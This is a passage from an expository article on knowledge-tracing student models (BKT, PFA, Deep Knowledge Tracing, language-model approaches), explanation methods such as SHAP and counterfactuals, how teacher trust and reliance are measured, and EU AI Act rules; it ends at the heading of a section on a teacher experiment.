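# Do Teachers Trust and Act on Transparent and Opaque Student Models?

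## Student models and what makes one transparent

A student model is software that estimates what a learner knows from their past answers or behaviour and presents the estimate to a teacher or a tutoring program. Such models began as part of intelligent tutoring systems, programs that set exercises, mark the answers and adapt what comes next to the learner. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced a way to update the estimate for one skill after every answer, and most later work starts from this method. Since 2015 many researchers have turned to neural networks, which can pick up patterns that the older formulas miss but whose internal numbers do not correspond to skills. Schools and software developers therefore choose between transparent models, whose few parameters and estimates a person can read directly, and opaque ones. The usual argument for transparent models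 is that teachers will trust them more, find them easier to use and make better decisions with them. Testing this argument requires care about what a teacher can see in each kind of model.

Teachers who work with a student model must repeatedly decide which task the learner should attempt next and when to stop teaching a skill. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) reports an experiment, examined in a later section, in which teachers made both decisions. The paper defines knowledge tracing broadly, as any procedure that takes a learner's sequence of right and wrong answers and returns a probability of success for every possible next task. These probabilities help teachers choose a task, since they can skip exercises that the learner will almost certainly get right or almost certainly get wrong. They are less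 helpful for deciding when to stop, because a high probability may only mean that the task is easy. For that decision, a teacher wants an ability estimate, which is an explicit number for the learner's current command of the skill, and a level of ability, called mastery, at which teaching should end.

### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), which grew out of Corbett and Anderson's work, treats each skill as either mastered or not mastered. Mastery cannot be observed directly, so the model keeps a running estimate of its probability, L. Besides the starting value of L, the standard version has three parameters per skill. The slip probability S is the chance that a learner who has mastered the skill answers incorrectly, the guess probability G is the chance that a learner who has not mastered it answers correctly, and the learning probability T is the chance of moving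 from non-mastery to mastery after one practice task.

Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, and Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, two descriptions of software for fitting the model, give the same update. It has two steps. Bayes' rule revises the probability of mastery in the light of the answer:

after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

after a wrong answer: L′ = L·S / (L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G))

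Then the model adds the chance that the learner has just learned the skill from the task:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

If a learner has a mastery probability of 0.4, with slip at 0.1, guess at 0.2 and learning at 0.15, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to about 0.79. A wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.4 to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the learning step then raises it to about 0.22. If the program's mastery threshold is 0.95, two right answers in a row end the teaching, because they take the estimate just past the threshold.

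For choosing a task, the model converts mastery into a chance of success, L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G. The learner in the example has a 48% chance of success on the next task, which rises to 75% after a right answer or falls to 35% after a wrong one. A teacher who doubts any of these figures can recalculate it by hand.

The parameters also describe the skill itself. Badrinath and colleagues fitted BKT to "Polynomial Factors", a topic in public data from the American tutoring platform ASSISTments, and estimated a starting mastery of about 0.17, a learning probability of 0.13 and a guess probability of 0.26. This means that about one in six learners starts with the skill, about one in eight of those who lack it learns it on each task, and a learner without it still answers correctly about a quarter of the time.

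### Performance Factors Analysis

Performance Factors Analysis (PFA) drops the switch and counts. For each skill it adds an intercept, a weight for every past success and a weight for every past failure, and a logistic function turns the total z into a probability:

z = β + γ × successes + ρ × failures

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a task needs several skills, the model adds their totals. If the intercept is −0.5, each success adds 0.3 and each failure adds 0.1, a learner with three successes and two failures has a total of −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.6, which corresponds to a success probability of about 65%. One more success would raise the probability to 71%.

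Maier, Baker and Stalzer (2021) explain in *Challenges to Applying Performance Factor Analysis to Existing Learning Systems* why a positive weight for failure is not necessarily a mistake. A failed attempt is evidence of weakness, but it is also practice, and the practice may outweigh the evidence. They still require success to have a larger weight than failure.

Khalid and colleagues treat the total z as the learner's ability estimate, but *Knowledge Inference*, a set of University of Pennsylvania course slides, notes that PFA expresses skill only as the probability of a correct answer. This matters when deciding whether a learner can stop practising. BKT estimates mastery separately from success on a task, whereas with PFA someone has to decide what total is high enough.

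The two models can also give conflicting results for the same record. Three right answers and two wrong ones give a PFA total of 0.6 in any order. With the BKT parameters used above, the mastery estimate ends at 0.97 if the two wrong answers came first and at 0.71 if they came last. A teacher following a 0.95 threshold would stop practice in the first case and continue it in the second. Both models are transparent, and the teacher can see why their results conflict. PFA adds up the whole history regardless of order, while BKT gives the most recent answers more influence.

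### Deep Knowledge Tracing

In 2015 Piech, Bassen and colleagues, in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, replaced the hand-built formulas with a recurrent neural network, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) codes each answer as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position shows which exercise the learner attempted and whether the answer was right. The network combines this input x with its previous summary, the hidden state h, to form a new hidden state, and from that computes a success probability y for every exercise:

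h(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t − 1) + b)

y(t) = σ(V·h(t) + c)

Here W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and tanh and σ are fixed functions that keep the numbers within bounds. Piech and colleagues used a hidden state of 200 numbers. For the 69 exercise types in their sample from the learning site Khan Academy, even this plain version of the network has 81,400 weights, while BKT with one skill per exercise type would need 276 parameters.

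The model could still be transparent at this size if each of the 200 numbers stood for something, but training does not ensure this. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the predictions, and many different hidden states produce identical predictions. For example, reversing the sign of any one of the 200 numbers, its constant, and every weight that connects it to the rest of the network leaves every prediction unchanged. A value of 0.8 in position 17 therefore cannot mean "strong in fractions", since a network that makes the same predictions would have −0.8 there. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) states that nobody can explicitly determine a learner's level of mastery from the hidden state.

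DKT gives a teacher a list of success probabilities to use in choosing a task. It has no number for deciding when to stop, so a designer has to invent a proxy. Its predicted chance of success on a skill can also fall after a right answer on that skill, and its predictions can swing from one step to the next. Yeung and Yeung set out to repair both faults in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* (2018). BKT produces a drop after a right answer only if its guess and slip values make no sense. Anyone can check those values, but DKT has no comparable values to check.

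Some researchers think the word "opaque" is too strong. Piech and colleagues themselves advertised "straightforward interpretation". They measured how strongly a right answer on one exercise raises the prediction for another, and recovered a plausible map of which exercises prepare students for which others. However, that map describes the curriculum, not the state of a particular learner. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, relate the network to item response theory, which underlies many standardised tests and predicts an answer from a person's ability and a question's properties. The comparison is apt because the output layer weighs a vector of learner quantities differently for each exercise. But the vector has 200 unnamed dimensions, so the mathematical similarity does not make it interpretable to a teacher.

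The accuracy gained by using an opaque model is also smaller than it first seemed. Piech and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. DKT reached 0.86 on ASSISTments data, against a previous best of 0.69. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, explain that this figure was inflated because the data release repeated an answer once for every skill attached to it, so models could in effect see the answer they were predicting. Without the duplicates, DKT scores between 0.73 and 0.75. Badrinath and colleagues add that allowing for forgetting brought BKT level with DKT on several datasets, though DKT still tends to be more accurate on large ones.

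### Models that predict risk

Another type of student model forecasts whether a learner will fail a course, fall behind or drop out, without tracking skills. The teacher then decides whom to contact and how to help. *KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) lists examples that predict whether a learner will pass a course or final exam, the risk of failing, and patterns of dropout in online learning. A risk score usually comes without estimates of the learner's ability in specific skills, so a teacher who wants to know why a learner scored badly depends on an explanation of which inputs raised or lowered the score. Much of the evidence on teachers and explanations comes from systems of this type.

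### Four things that go by the name of transparency

Papers on student models use "transparent" and "interpretable" for at least four different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

One source of transparency is readable parameters, as in BKT and PFA, but their interpretation is only as reliable as the fitted values. Pradhan and colleagues note a well-known weakness of BKT, that quite different parameter values may explain the same answers equally well, so a "learning probability" of 0.13 may not be the only defensible one. Parameter values can also conflict with their intended meaning, which researchers call degeneracy. Maier and colleagues fitted PFA to data from 3,073 students in 46 schools taking an American sixth-grade mathematics course. For six skills (9%), the weight for success was negative, as if a right answer made the learner worse. For seven more, neither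 successes nor failures made any difference. All of these skills were rare in the data, and the model's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. Pooling the rare skills under one shared set of parameters removed it. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the wider point that a model can fit the data well and still have meaningless parameters.

A displayed ability estimate is different from a transparent model. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) reviews open learner models, which are student models that their users can inspect and sometimes correct. One tutor in the review shows BKT's mastery probabilities as bars that grow or shrink after each problem. The bars show the estimate but not the slip and guess values behind it. An opaque model such as DKT can also supply an estimate to display. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) describes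 a simple method, which averages DKT's predicted success over all the items a student has answered for a skill and treats the mean as an estimate of knowledge. The result looks like BKT's bar on a screen, but it depends on which items are averaged, and easy items raise it.

Several deep models instead build the estimate into the network. *RegKT* (2026) adds a training penalty that pulls a deep model towards item response theory. *DIKT* (2026) forces its predictions to pass through named skill levels that grow along a logistic curve. A teacher could read those levels, but not the thousands of weights that produce them.

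Post-hoc explanations use a second method to account for an opaque model's output without changing the model. The most common kind scores the importance of each input. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the opaque model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Because the copies are altered at random, a second run can give different weights, and Padi and colleagues cite published evidence that this happens.

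SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and assigns part of it to each input. Suppose a model gives learners an average 66% chance of succeeding at a task but gives one learner 41%. SHAP might assign −18 points to low past accuracy on the skill, −12 to the difficulty of the problem and +5 to the amount of practice, for a total of −25. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction, using fixed weights, when that input is added to each possible set of the others. The calculation requires choosing how to fill in missing inputs, and there is no single correct way to do this. The choice matters most when inputs overlap, such as past accuracy on one skill and past accuracy overall, because SHAP can then shift credit from one to the other.

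A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to make another prediction. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a learner has a predicted chance of 0.34 on decimal division, and the explanation lists earlier wrong answers that, had they been right, would have changed the prediction to "correct". Their method changes only wrong answers to right ones and prioritises skills close to the target. This seems more useful to a teacher than a list of weights because it suggests what to practise. On real data, though, the method had to change about 50 answers, a quarter of the learner's history, to reverse one prediction, and it succeeded in 93% of cases. Two older methods needed 67 and 76 changes. Kim and colleagues make the list more manageable by converting it into an ordered series of skills. The explanation shows how changing the learner's record would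 change the prediction, but it does not establish that practising those skills would teach the learner decimal division.

The last property is disclosure of accuracy and limits, which doesn't require any view of the model's workings. A developer can publish error rates for DKT as easily as for BKT. Accuracy figures do need a point of comparison, however. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data from an online learning platform. The best model was 72.8% accurate, compared with 66.5% for a baseline that used each question's average success rate and ignored the individual student. Disclosure also includes uncertainty about the individual learner. Most BKT software produces one number per parameter, but the package by Pradhan and colleagues produces a range, so a mastery estimate of 0.79 could appear with its margin of error. Another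 limit, which dashboards rarely show, is that an estimate may predict the next answer inside the program but be a weak guide to what the learner takes away from it. Khalid and colleagues report a finding by Scruggs and colleagues that, in a learning game, a very simple baseline predicted scores on a later test better than most tracing models' ability estimates did.

### Faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what the model actually does. An explanation can be clear and plausible without being faithful. For example, a dashboard might attribute a low prediction to a learner's recent mistakes when the model in fact based it on the difficulty of the question. A teacher who then assigns revision is acting on a wrong explanation. BKT and PFA avoid this problem because the formula that produces the estimate also explains it, but the estimate can still be wrong about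 the learner.

Post-hoc explanations need to be tested for faithfulness. Padi and colleagues trained a model made of several hundred decision trees on thirteen named features of student behaviour, such as past accuracy and time since last practice. They ranked the features by SHAP, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. Removing the top features reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, as it should if the ranking is faithful. But two simpler importance rankings did about as well on the test, so the result supports sensible rankings in general more than SHAP in particular. The test also revealed an error in an earlier version, in which one feature leaked the correct answer. SHAP gave that feature 36% of the total importance, and the ranking failed the test until the researchers fixed the feature.

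The rankings in that study were also very stable across repeated runs, with rank correlations of 0.989 or more, but a stable method can still misdescribe the model in the same way every time. A larger problem for classroom use is that the removal test checks a ranking over the whole dataset, while a teacher reads an explanation for one learner on one task. Padi and colleagues present their student-level examples only as illustrations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a criterion closer to the teacher's situation, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, a teacher who has read the explanation should be better able to predict how the estimate will change after another wrong answer.

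Built-in explanations can also be incomplete. Many deep tracing models use attention, a mechanism that gives each past answer a weight, and *Explainable Knowledge Tracing via Probabilistic Embeddings and Pattern-based Reasoning* (2026) classes these models as interpretable by design. Padi and colleagues say it is contested whether attention weights count as explanations. A heatmap of past answers shows where the network placed weight at one stage of its calculation, but later stages may use that information in ways the heatmap doesn't show.

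### Student models built on language models

Large language models, the technology behind general chatbots, now appear in student modelling in several roles, and transparency works out differently in each.

Language models used as predictors receive the learner's history as text and predict whether the next response will be right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that general models did this poorly. GPT-4o-mini reached 58.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, while three small specialised tracing models reached 72% to 73%. The language models tested were cheap ones, well behind the best of late 2026, so the ranking may not last. The ranking matters little for transparency, since a bare yes or no from a language model gives a teacher even less to inspect than DKT does.

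Language models can be used to explain another model's output in sentences. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) reports on one that explains skill estimates and recommends next steps. Faithfulness is a particular concern with these models because they write fluently whether or not the explanation is true. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) addresses this by auditing each explanation. Among other things, the audit checks that the contributions cited add up to the stated estimate, that the features named actually influenced the model, and that the recommended action matches the one the underlying analysis implies.

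When a language model explains its own judgement, no such arithmetic is available. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls these self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because the model generates them by the same process as the prediction, without access to information about how it made the prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is more favourable, arguing that self-explanations help observers predict the model's behaviour. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation may help predict what a model will do without recording how it decided. The question is still fairly open in education. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), which compares language-model rationales with SHAP in the grading of teaching quality, notes that nobody had systematically made that comparison before.

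For teachers, the most interesting use of a language model is to write the estimate itself. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one model to summarise what the learner knows in a short text, and a second model to predict answers from that text alone. All the information the second model has about the learner is therefore in words that a teacher can read. The text can also include details that a mastery score cannot. For one simulated student, a conventional model gave scores for four operations, including 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division, while the written summary described trouble with negative numbers and with multiplying by 6 or 7.

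Because the student was simulated, its actual weaknesses were known. The student did go wrong with negative numbers and with any operation involving 6, but had no special problem with 7. It also forgot to carry in addition, which the published summary does not mention, and had mastered subtraction, which the summary lists as a weakness. The summary was therefore readable and informative but partly wrong. The design guarantees that the prediction is based on the summary, but not that the summary is true, and how the second model turns the text into a probability is as hidden as in any other neural network. Unlike DKT, however, the design lets a teacher who knows from class that the learner subtracts well edit the summary, and the second model then predicts from the corrected text.

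## The argument for transparency and how each step is measured

People who recommend transparent student models usually expect teachers to see the reasons for an estimate, understand them, trust the model as much as its quality deserves, and follow or overrule its advice accordingly, so that students learn more. Any of these steps can fail, and researchers measure each one differently, so evidence that teachers understand or like a transparent model does not show that they make better decisions with it.

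For example, a tutoring program that uses BKT might advise a teacher to end practice on a skill after two right answers raise the learner's estimate from 0.4 to 0.95, as in the earlier example. The teacher checks the parameters and sees that the guess probability is 0.2, although both questions were true-or-false, where a guess succeeds half the time. With a guess probability of 0.5, the same answers would have raised the estimate only to 0.78. The teacher therefore sets more practice, which helps a learner who had been guessing. If the program had used DKT, the teacher could still have noticed that the questions were easy to guess, but could not have told whether the network's estimate already accounted for this.

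Even when every step works, the effect on learning may be small. Suppose transparency improves teachers' understanding by half a standard deviation, and each later step passes on half of the change. The match between trust and quality then improves by 0.25 standard deviations, decisions by about 0.13 and learning by about 0.06. A simple randomised trial would need about 4,000 students in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and more if it assigned whole classes. This probably helps explain why most studies measure only the earlier steps.

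### Seeing and understanding the reasons

A teacher who can follow a calculation can compare it with what they know from class. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) borrow the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term "simulatability" for a system whose user can trace each step from input to decision. BKT meets this standard for one learner and one skill, but a whole class is harder. Thirty learners and twenty skills produce 600 mastery estimates, calculated using another 80 parameters. A teacher with ten minutes between lessons can read any one of these numbers but cannot take them all in. Critics call this overload, and it affects transparent models as well as explanations of opaque ones.

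Teachers may also want different information from what the developer provides. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The people who have to act on the prediction want to know other things, such as how it would change after a feasible intervention, or whether the data are reliable in all conditions. The paper recommends matching the detail of an explanation to the user's expertise. For a teacher, that might mean replacing four parameters with a sentence such as "two right answers, both on questions that are easy to guess". However, each simplification leaves something out, and at some point the explanation no longer describes the model accurately.

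Training is another remedy. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of the European Digital Education Hub, observes that the general public does not know what to ask an AI system and lacks the training to understand its explanations. Training could help teachers considerably, but if only the teachers with the transparent model receive a lesson on how student models work, any advantage they show may come from the lesson rather than the transparency.

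Researchers can check whether teachers see an explanation by logging clicks or tracking eye movements. To measure understanding, they either ask teachers how well they understand the model or test them. In a typical test, teachers see a learner's record and predict what the model's estimate will be after one more wrong answer. Tests take more work to prepare, but self-ratings are a poor substitute. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain them. A teacher who has read a neat explanation may similarly overestimate how well they understand the model.

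### Ease of use

Information about the model takes up space on the screen, so researchers often ask whether it makes the program easier or harder to use. They usually measure this with the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire John Brooke devised in the 1980s. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable (for example, that the user would like to use the system often), and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable (for example, that the system is unnecessarily complex).

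To score the scale, a researcher subtracts 1 from each answer to a favourable statement and subtracts each answer to an unfavourable statement from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. A teacher who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one has a total of 30 and a score of 75, while a teacher who gives only neutral answers scores 50.

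The SUS score is not a percentage, although it looks like one. The usability researcher Jeff Sauro found an average score of 68 across about 500 studies, so a program that scores 60 is below average even if most of its users' answers lean towards approval. SUS measures only subjective usability. Its statements do not cover whether the user understands why the system gave its advice or whether the advice was any good. A teacher may therefore rate a program as very easy to use because accepting a recommendation takes one click, even if the recommendations are wrong.

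### Trust in proportion to quality

Kieser and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting transparency to affect trust. Users generally don't know how learning platforms make decisions, and this lowers their trust when a decision looks unjustified or wrong. So an opaque model whose advice always looks reasonable may lose no trust. More trust is not always the aim, since a good explanation of a poor model should lower the teacher's trust in it.

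Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies and built a widely used three-layer model of what trust depends on. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the workload, the risks and the user's own expertise and confidence. Learned trust comes from what the user has heard about the system and from experience with it, and it changes as the user watches the system succeed or fail. In this model, transparency is a design feature, along with appearance, ease of use and the user's level of control. These features affect how the user perceives the system's performance, and that perception affects learned trust.

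On this account, transparency is one of many influences on trust. A teacher who has heard colleagues complain about a program starts with low trust in it. If the program even once recommends that a learner who plainly cannot do fractions stop practicing them, the teacher might lose more trust than any display of parameters could restore. This account also suggests that short and long studies should produce different results. In half an hour a teacher sees few errors, so their answers mostly reflect first impressions and the look of the screen. Over a school year, the program's record should matter more.

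Hoff and Bashir also separate trust from reliance and list conditions that weaken the connection between them, such as limits on the user's freedom to decide. For example, a teacher may follow a recommendation they distrust because there is no time to check it, or ignore one they trust because the school requires every class to finish the chapter by Friday.

#### What quality means

Teachers can match their trust to a model's quality only if they know that quality, and a single accuracy figure can hide it. Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical early-warning system applied to 1,000 students, of whom 50 fail a physics exam. The system flags 80 students, of whom 30 fail and 50 pass, and misses the other 20 who fail. Its accuracy is 93%, but only 37.5% of its warnings are right, and it misses 40% of the students who need help. A rule that predicted a pass for everyone would be more accurate,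 at 95%.

A teacher should therefore trust this system's warnings much less than its all-clears, of which only about 2% are wrong. The teacher could learn this from separate error rates for warnings and all-clears, but not from readable parameters. Kieser and colleagues also urge developers to report how uncertain the system is about each student, since a teacher who is thinking of sending one student to summer school can learn little about that student from averages over 1,000.

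#### Control over the model

Open learner models are the longest-studied way of showing people such estimates. Conati and colleagues distinguish models that users can only view from those whose estimates they can negotiate and those they can edit at will. In a negotiable model that Mabbott and Bull described in 2006, a student who disputes an estimate sees the earlier answers that support it. A student who still disagrees can change the estimate by answering more questions on that point.

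Letting people correct a model freely may not make them trust it more. Mabbott and Bull found that students liked the editable version least. The students did not trust their own judgement and expected guidance from the system. Conati and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal and report that later editable models worked well when the system gave detailed support. Teachers might react differently because they know the class and have more reason than students to trust their own corrections.

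#### False confidence

An explanation can lead a teacher to trust a model more than is warranted. A teacher has little chance of detecting an unfaithful explanation from the screen, and even a faithful one can mislead. In the true-or-false example, a dashboard could truthfully explain that it rated the learner ready to move on "because of two right answers in a row". A busy teacher might find this convincing and not ask how easy the questions were. The same teacher might have looked at the learner's work if the program had given no reason. Transparency helps here only if the teacher uses it to check the advice.

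#### Measuring trust with TOAST

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton, Porter and colleagues published in 2020, is a questionnaire of nine statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Four statements form the understanding subscale, which covers whether the user understands what the system should do, how it carries out its tasks, and its capabilities and limitations. The other five form the performance subscale, which covers whether the system helps the user reach their goals, behaves consistently and as it should, rarely surprises them, and gives information they feel comfortable relying on. Researchers average the ratings within each subscale.

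Scoring the subscales separately helps test the chain. Transparency should raise the understanding score whatever the model's quality, while the performance score should rise for a good model and fall for a bad one. A teacher with an understanding score of 6 and a performance score of 3 may have judged a weak model correctly. Khalid and colleagues used both SUS and TOAST in the experiment described in the next section.

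TOAST measures how people feel about a system and what they believe about it. Like any self-rating, its understanding subscale can be inaccurate, and a high performance score is desirable only if the system performs well. To find out whether trust depends on quality, researchers have to vary the system's quality, for example by giving some teachers a deliberately worse model, and see whether the scores change.

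### Following and overruling advice

Researchers measure reliance by checking whether the teacher followed the system's advice and whether that advice was right, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Teacher follows the advice | Teacher overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Many studies report only how often people accept advice, which combines the two cells on the left. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Two groups of teachers each judge 100 cases, deciding yes or no whether a learner should stop practising a skill. The system's advice is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. One group sees the advice with explanations, and the other sees only the advice.

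| Outcome | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice | 63 | 49 |
| Overrule right advice | 7 | 21 |
| Follow wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Overrule wrong advice | 9 | 21 |
| Total advice followed | 84 | 58 |
| Total correct decisions | 72 | 70 |

Explanations raise the number of recommendations that teachers accept from 58 to 84, which a developer could advertise as a large gain in trust. Correct decisions rise only from 70 to 72, because teachers with explanations accept 14 more correct recommendations but also 12 more wrong ones. A teacher who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 70 correct decisions, so the explanations and the teachers' own judgement together add only two.

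The teachers with explanations are also worse at telling good advice from bad. They follow 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong, a difference of 20 percentage points. The teachers without explanations follow 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, a difference of 40 points. The group with explanations still makes slightly more correct decisions overall because it accepts more advice and most of the advice is right.

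With a weaker model it would not pay. Let p be the share of advice that is right, and suppose that teachers go on accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates. The share of correct decisions is then:

with explanations: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

without explanations: 0.7p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7

Teachers with and without explanations make the same number of correct decisions when p is two-thirds. If the advice is right in half of the cases, teachers with explanations make 60 correct decisions in 100 and teachers without them make 70. Explanations that affect behaviour in the same way would therefore help slightly in one school and do real harm in another with a worse model.

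A teacher who overrules wrong yes-or-no advice is automatically right, but one who rejects a badly chosen next task still has to find a better one among perhaps fifty, and may not. When there are many options, researchers have to score the teacher's final choice as well as whether it matched the advice. They also have to decide what counts as right. Nobody can observe whether a real learner has mastered a skill, so some experiments use simulated students, whose true ability the researcher knows.

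Acceptance also includes cases where the teacher would have made the same choice anyway. To separate influence from agreement, some researchers ask teachers for a decision first, then show them the advice and let them revise the decision. For numerical judgements, they calculate the weight of advice, which is the teacher's change divided by the distance between the first judgement and the advice. If a teacher puts a learner's mastery at 40%, sees an estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. In a classroom, though, teachers don't normally write down their own judgement before they look at the dashboard, and doing so may make them think harder than usual.

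### From better decisions to learning

The last step in the argument is that better teaching decisions lead to more learning. Learners who practise what they have not mastered, and move on when they have, should learn more in the same time. But a better decision may have little effect if the teacher has no time to act on it, if the next exercise is poor, or if the teacher would have spotted the problem a day later anyway. Researchers measure this step by testing learners before and after teaching, ideally with teachers or classes randomly assigned to a transparent or opaque model.

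Tutoring systems that contain student models seem to help students learn. Conati and colleagues cite formal studies in which students learned more with these systems than by practising problems in class or small groups, with gains comparable to those from human tutors. These results support adaptive tutoring but do not show that transparency helps, because the program can use the model's estimates to choose tasks and hints whether or not a teacher sees them.

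Open learner models provide more direct evidence. TARDIS, a program that coaches young people at risk of unemployment for job interviews, uses machine learning to judge behaviour such as gaze and vocal energy, and shows its judgements as pie charts. In a controlled study of 28 students aged 16 to 18, the 14 who could see the model improved significantly in key behaviours. Long and Aleven (2017) asked students to assess their own skills before looking at bars that showed BKT's estimates, and the students who used this system learned significantly more.

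In both studies the students saw estimates but not the model's parameters, and TARDIS produced its gains with machine-learned judgements. Fourteen students per group is also very few, and Long and Aleven's result may be due as much to the self-assessment as to the bars. Most importantly for the argument about teachers, both studies showed the estimates to learners, not teachers. The closest TARDIS comes to the classroom case is human coaches using its charts when they discuss an interview with a student. Conati and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers had not yet systematically investigated whether interpretable models benefit students, teachers or both, and when.

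### Does transparency cost accuracy?

If transparent models predict worse, their advice may be wrong more often, and the teacher has to compensate for the errors. Bellas and colleagues report that education, like health care, prioritizes explainability even when the model is less accurate as a result. They also warn against dismissing complex models too early, since methods for explaining them are improving.

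For knowledge tracing, the loss ranges from nothing to a modest amount, depending on the data and the simple model chosen. Besides forgetting, BKT also benefits from allowing for differences in ability between students and for skills discovered from the data. *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) added all three, and the extended BKT predicted as well as DKT. *When Is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) compared the main types of model on nine datasets. Logistic regression with well-chosen inputs, a relative of PFA, did best on datasets of moderate size and on those with very many answers per student. DKT again did best on large datasets, and where the exact order and timing of answers mattered most. Standard BKT predicted less well than both.

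These results weaken the claim that accuracy requires an opaque model, but making a simple model accurate enough to match DKT can make it harder for a teacher to read. Extended BKT has more parameters than the version a teacher can recalculate by hand. The best logistic regressions have a separate weight for every question, so a teacher can follow each addition but would struggle to review the whole model.

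Whether a remaining gap in accuracy matters depends on what teachers do with the advice. Suppose an opaque model is right in 73 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a transparent one in 71. A teacher who follows every recommendation does better with the opaque model. But if the transparent model enables the teacher to overrule five recommendations, four of them rightly, the teacher makes 71 + 4 − 1 = 74 correct decisions, one more than by always following the opaque model. Teachers can therefore easily make up the two-point loss, but only if they can recognise wrong advice.

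### Legal reasons for transparency

Students may also need to challenge a decision about them, which is a legal reason for transparency that does not depend on trust or learning. Under the EU AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output (Article 14). A person seriously harmed by a decision based on such a system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role from the organisation that used it (Article 86). Neither article requires a transparent model, and Bellas and colleagues note that the Act nowhere says explicitly that AI must be explainable. Many student models may not be subject to these duties, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tutoring systems, adaptive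 exercises and analytics for teachers that only support learning. The same software becomes high-risk if its reports help to decide grades, or if a school uses it to place students in a course. Kieser and colleagues took a broader view in 2025, writing that the Act treats most educational AI as high-risk. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for education, including those on oversight, to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026). The amendment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, exempts most older systems until their design changes significantly, but gives those intended for public authorities a deadline of 2 August 2030. It does not change the date of Article 86, but that right covers only high-risk systems and so will probably mean little to students before December 2027.

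## The direct test: teachers choosing tasks with transparent and opaque models

Khalid and colleagues compared BKT, PFA and DKT in two studies to find out whether teachers decide better with a transparent model. In one study a program made every teaching decision from the model's output, and in the other twelve university teachers made the decisions. Both studies used simulated students. The researchers predicted that these students would reach mastery in fewer tasks with the transparent models, BKT and PFA, than with DKT, which is opaque. This happened when the program made the decisions but not when the teachers did, although the teachers rated the transparent models higher.

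In the paper, a model is interpretable if it gives an explicit ability estimate for each skill. BKT and PFA also have readable parameters, but the teachers never saw them. The experiment therefore tests the effect of showing an ability estimate, which is only one of the properties called transparency.

Khalid and colleagues describe their work as the first user study to compare the interpretability of knowledge tracing models. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier user study by Lu and colleagues (2024), in which students and teachers read SHAP-based sentences naming a weak skill and the other skills that had influenced the prediction. The explanations raised trust, credibility and knowledge. So teachers had seen such explanations before, but apparently nobody had compared the decisions they made with different models.

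### Four tasks, two skills

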